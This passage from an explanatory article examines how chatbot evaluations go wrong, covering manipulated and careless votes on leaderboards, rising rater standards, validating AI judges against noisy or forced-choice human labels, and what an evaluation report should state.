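The researchers chose these votes for their effect on the ranking, and removing the same number at random would rarely change it. The result means the top two models were practically tied, and a site could show this by ranking them equally. MT-Bench's ranking was more robust. Huang and colleagues credit its expert raters and carefully written prompts, but they also found that robustness depends on the gaps between scores, so the scores of its top models may simply have been further apart.

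Zhao and colleagues studied careless voting by replacing some of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and following three of the 64 models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. Much of this movement was probably chance, which more votes would reduce. Random answering at that rate increases the number of votes needed by only 23%. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, and small changes in score can move a model several places when many models have similar scores.

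Collecting more votes does not help if the same share of them is hostile. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately cast 10% of votes for a chosen model, each of the three models they tried rose by at least four places. A model that would otherwise win half its comparisons wins 55% if a tenth of the votes always favour it. This raises its rating by about 35 Elo points, five times the gap between the two Gemini models in the November 2026 ranking.

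*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends verifying voters, limiting how often they can vote and improving the detection of suspicious activity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies another risk in Arena's policy of telling companies when testing of their models begins and which aliases the models have. Stricter controls can deter voters, because open sites attract many of them by being free and easy to use.

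### Voters who become harder to please

Votes can also change because people's standards rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions that companies had promised not to change.

For the same pair of models, the share of votes for Arena's "both are bad" option rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when 2024 voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

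A change in who was voting does not fully explain the rise, because returning voters also became harsher. However, the study identifies voters by internet address, which several people may share. The researchers controlled for the prompts' language and difficulty, but the data did not include the prompts' text, so the difficulty ratings came from an AI model. The prompts may have become harder in ways those ratings missed.

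A company that asks raters each month whether its chatbot's answers are acceptable could therefore see a decline even if the chatbot hasn't changed. One solution is to include the same pairs in every round and subtract any change in their ratings. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average increase for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Rankings based only on which answer won do not need this correction.

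### Checking an AI judge against people

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model, called an AI judge, compare the two answers instead. They usually validate the judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels, so flaws in those labels make the validation less reliable.

Suppose people split 80 to 20 on every pair. One judge picks the majority's answer 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. The table shows how often each would match a single human label.

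| Judge | Attentive raters | Raters attend to 70% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the majority's answer | 80% | 71% |
| Picks it 90% of the time | 74% | 67% |
| Picks it 80% of the time | 68% | 63% |

Random answering shrinks the gap between any two judges by 30%, so developers need about twice as many labels to tell them apart. A score of 71% could be poor or the best possible, depending on how reliable the raters are.

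Developers should therefore also measure how well people agree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, when sorting texts into categories, AI models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed among themselves. A group of 165 US crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. Developers who tested a judge against labels from such a group might blame the judge for the crowdworkers' errors.

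Average agreement can also hide how an AI judge behaves when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge response pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and counted how often it picked a winner.

| Human labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreement on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Opposing preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. When people disagreed over whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge preferred the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and requests for clarification 6.9. An evaluation with this judge would penalise a company for a cautious policy that many people support.

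Zhang and colleagues recommend evaluating general ability only on questions where people largely agree. That would remove the unfair penalty, but it would also leave out the questions where developers most need to know how users differ. Reporting results separately for questions with and without broad agreement would preserve that information. A judge that names a winner on a divided pair isn't always wrong, since a 60–40 split has a majority. The judge's instructions should make clear whether to predict the majority or report a division.

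### When forced labels select the wrong judge

A single rater may also find more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that forced-choice labels hide this and can lead developers to select the wrong LLM judge.

Suppose that out of 100 comments, 30 are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless, and people consider either label reasonable for the other 30 but choose "harmless" when they have to pick one. For these 30, Judge 1 also chooses "harmless" but rates only that label as reasonable. Judge 2 rates both labels as reasonable, as people do, but chooses "toxic" when it has to pick one.

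| Test | Judge 1 matches people | Judge 2 matches people |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one label | 100% | 70% |
| Mark every comment that could reasonably be called toxic | 70% | 100% |

A company that wants to remove every comment that could reasonably count as toxic should use Judge 2, but the usual validation would select Judge 1.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial AI models as judges on 11 tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Judges chosen using forced labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the researchers' method, which lets raters mark every reasonable answer. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, the best judge for one toxicity task ranked seventh when tested against forced labels.

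The human side of this comparison was partly simulated because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of values based on how the AI judges behaved. The experiments show that forced labels can cause a serious mistake, but its size depends on how people choose when they would accept either label. The tasks also involved judging specific qualities rather than stating a preference between two answers.

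The researchers' simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option, or "tie" when raters compare two answers. If a project has forced labels, it can collect both kinds of answer for a small sample and estimate how one translates into the other. In the experiments, 100 such paired ratings worked almost as well as the full information. If only forced labels are available, developers should compare the judge with the split of human votes rather than with the majority answer.

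Developers can test an AI judge's consistency without human labels by swapping the order of the two answers it compares. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models this way, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable judges gave inconsistent verdicts on about a quarter of the pairs. Such similar answers are hard to judge, so inconsistency may be less common when the answers differ more. A judge whose verdicts change on many pairs is unreliable on those pairs, even if its average matches human labels well.

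### What an evaluation report should state

Readers need to know how researchers obtained an agreement figure. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected five crowdworkers' answers per task for a dataset about how long everyday activities last. If Krippendorff's alpha for a batch was below 0.6, the researchers discarded all answers from the worker with the lowest estimated competence, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68. Because the paper describes this rule, readers can tell that 0.68 partly reflects the removals and does not show how well the original workers agreed.

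*LLMAdBench* is a useful example for other parts of a report. It defines each of its six questions, lists the answer options, keeps ties as a separate answer and mentions the attention check. Ai and colleagues repeatedly split the conversations into random halves and found that both halves gave nearly the same average preferences for where to put the advertisement (reliability of 0.97 to 0.98). With only four positions to compare, these averages can be stable even if individual raters often disagree, so a report should also include agreement between raters.

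The table lists what a report on two chatbots should contain, with an invented example.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | "Which answer would you rather receive?" | Shows whether raters gave their own views or applied a policy |
| Answer options | A, B, equally good, cannot judge | A forced choice can turn a weak leaning into a clear win |
| Raters and date | 80 people from one crowdwork site, November 2026 | Other groups may differ, and standards change |
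| Number of judgements | 1,600 pairs, each on a different question, 20 per rater | Repeated votes provide less evidence |
| Checks | Five golden questions per rater | A reader can estimate how many careless people passed |
| Exclusions | 5 of 85 people removed for missing two or more; A's share is 54.4% with them and 55.0% without | Shows whether the rule changed the result |
| Agreement | 62% on 200 pairs that a second person judged; κ = 0.35, coded by side | Kappa depends on the coding |
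| Tie handling | 800 votes for A, 640 for B and 160 ties, counted as half votes | A reader can recalculate the result another way |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 51.8% to 58.2%, allowing for similar answers from the same rater | 1,600 fully independent votes would give a narrower interval |
| Smallest detectable lead | 4.6 points, with 80% power | Shows what the study could have missed |

Lee recommends including the last item because readers often take an inconclusive result as evidence that two models are equally good. In this example, the interval lies above 50%, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If A had won 52% of the vote, the study could not have ruled out either a tie or a five-point lead.
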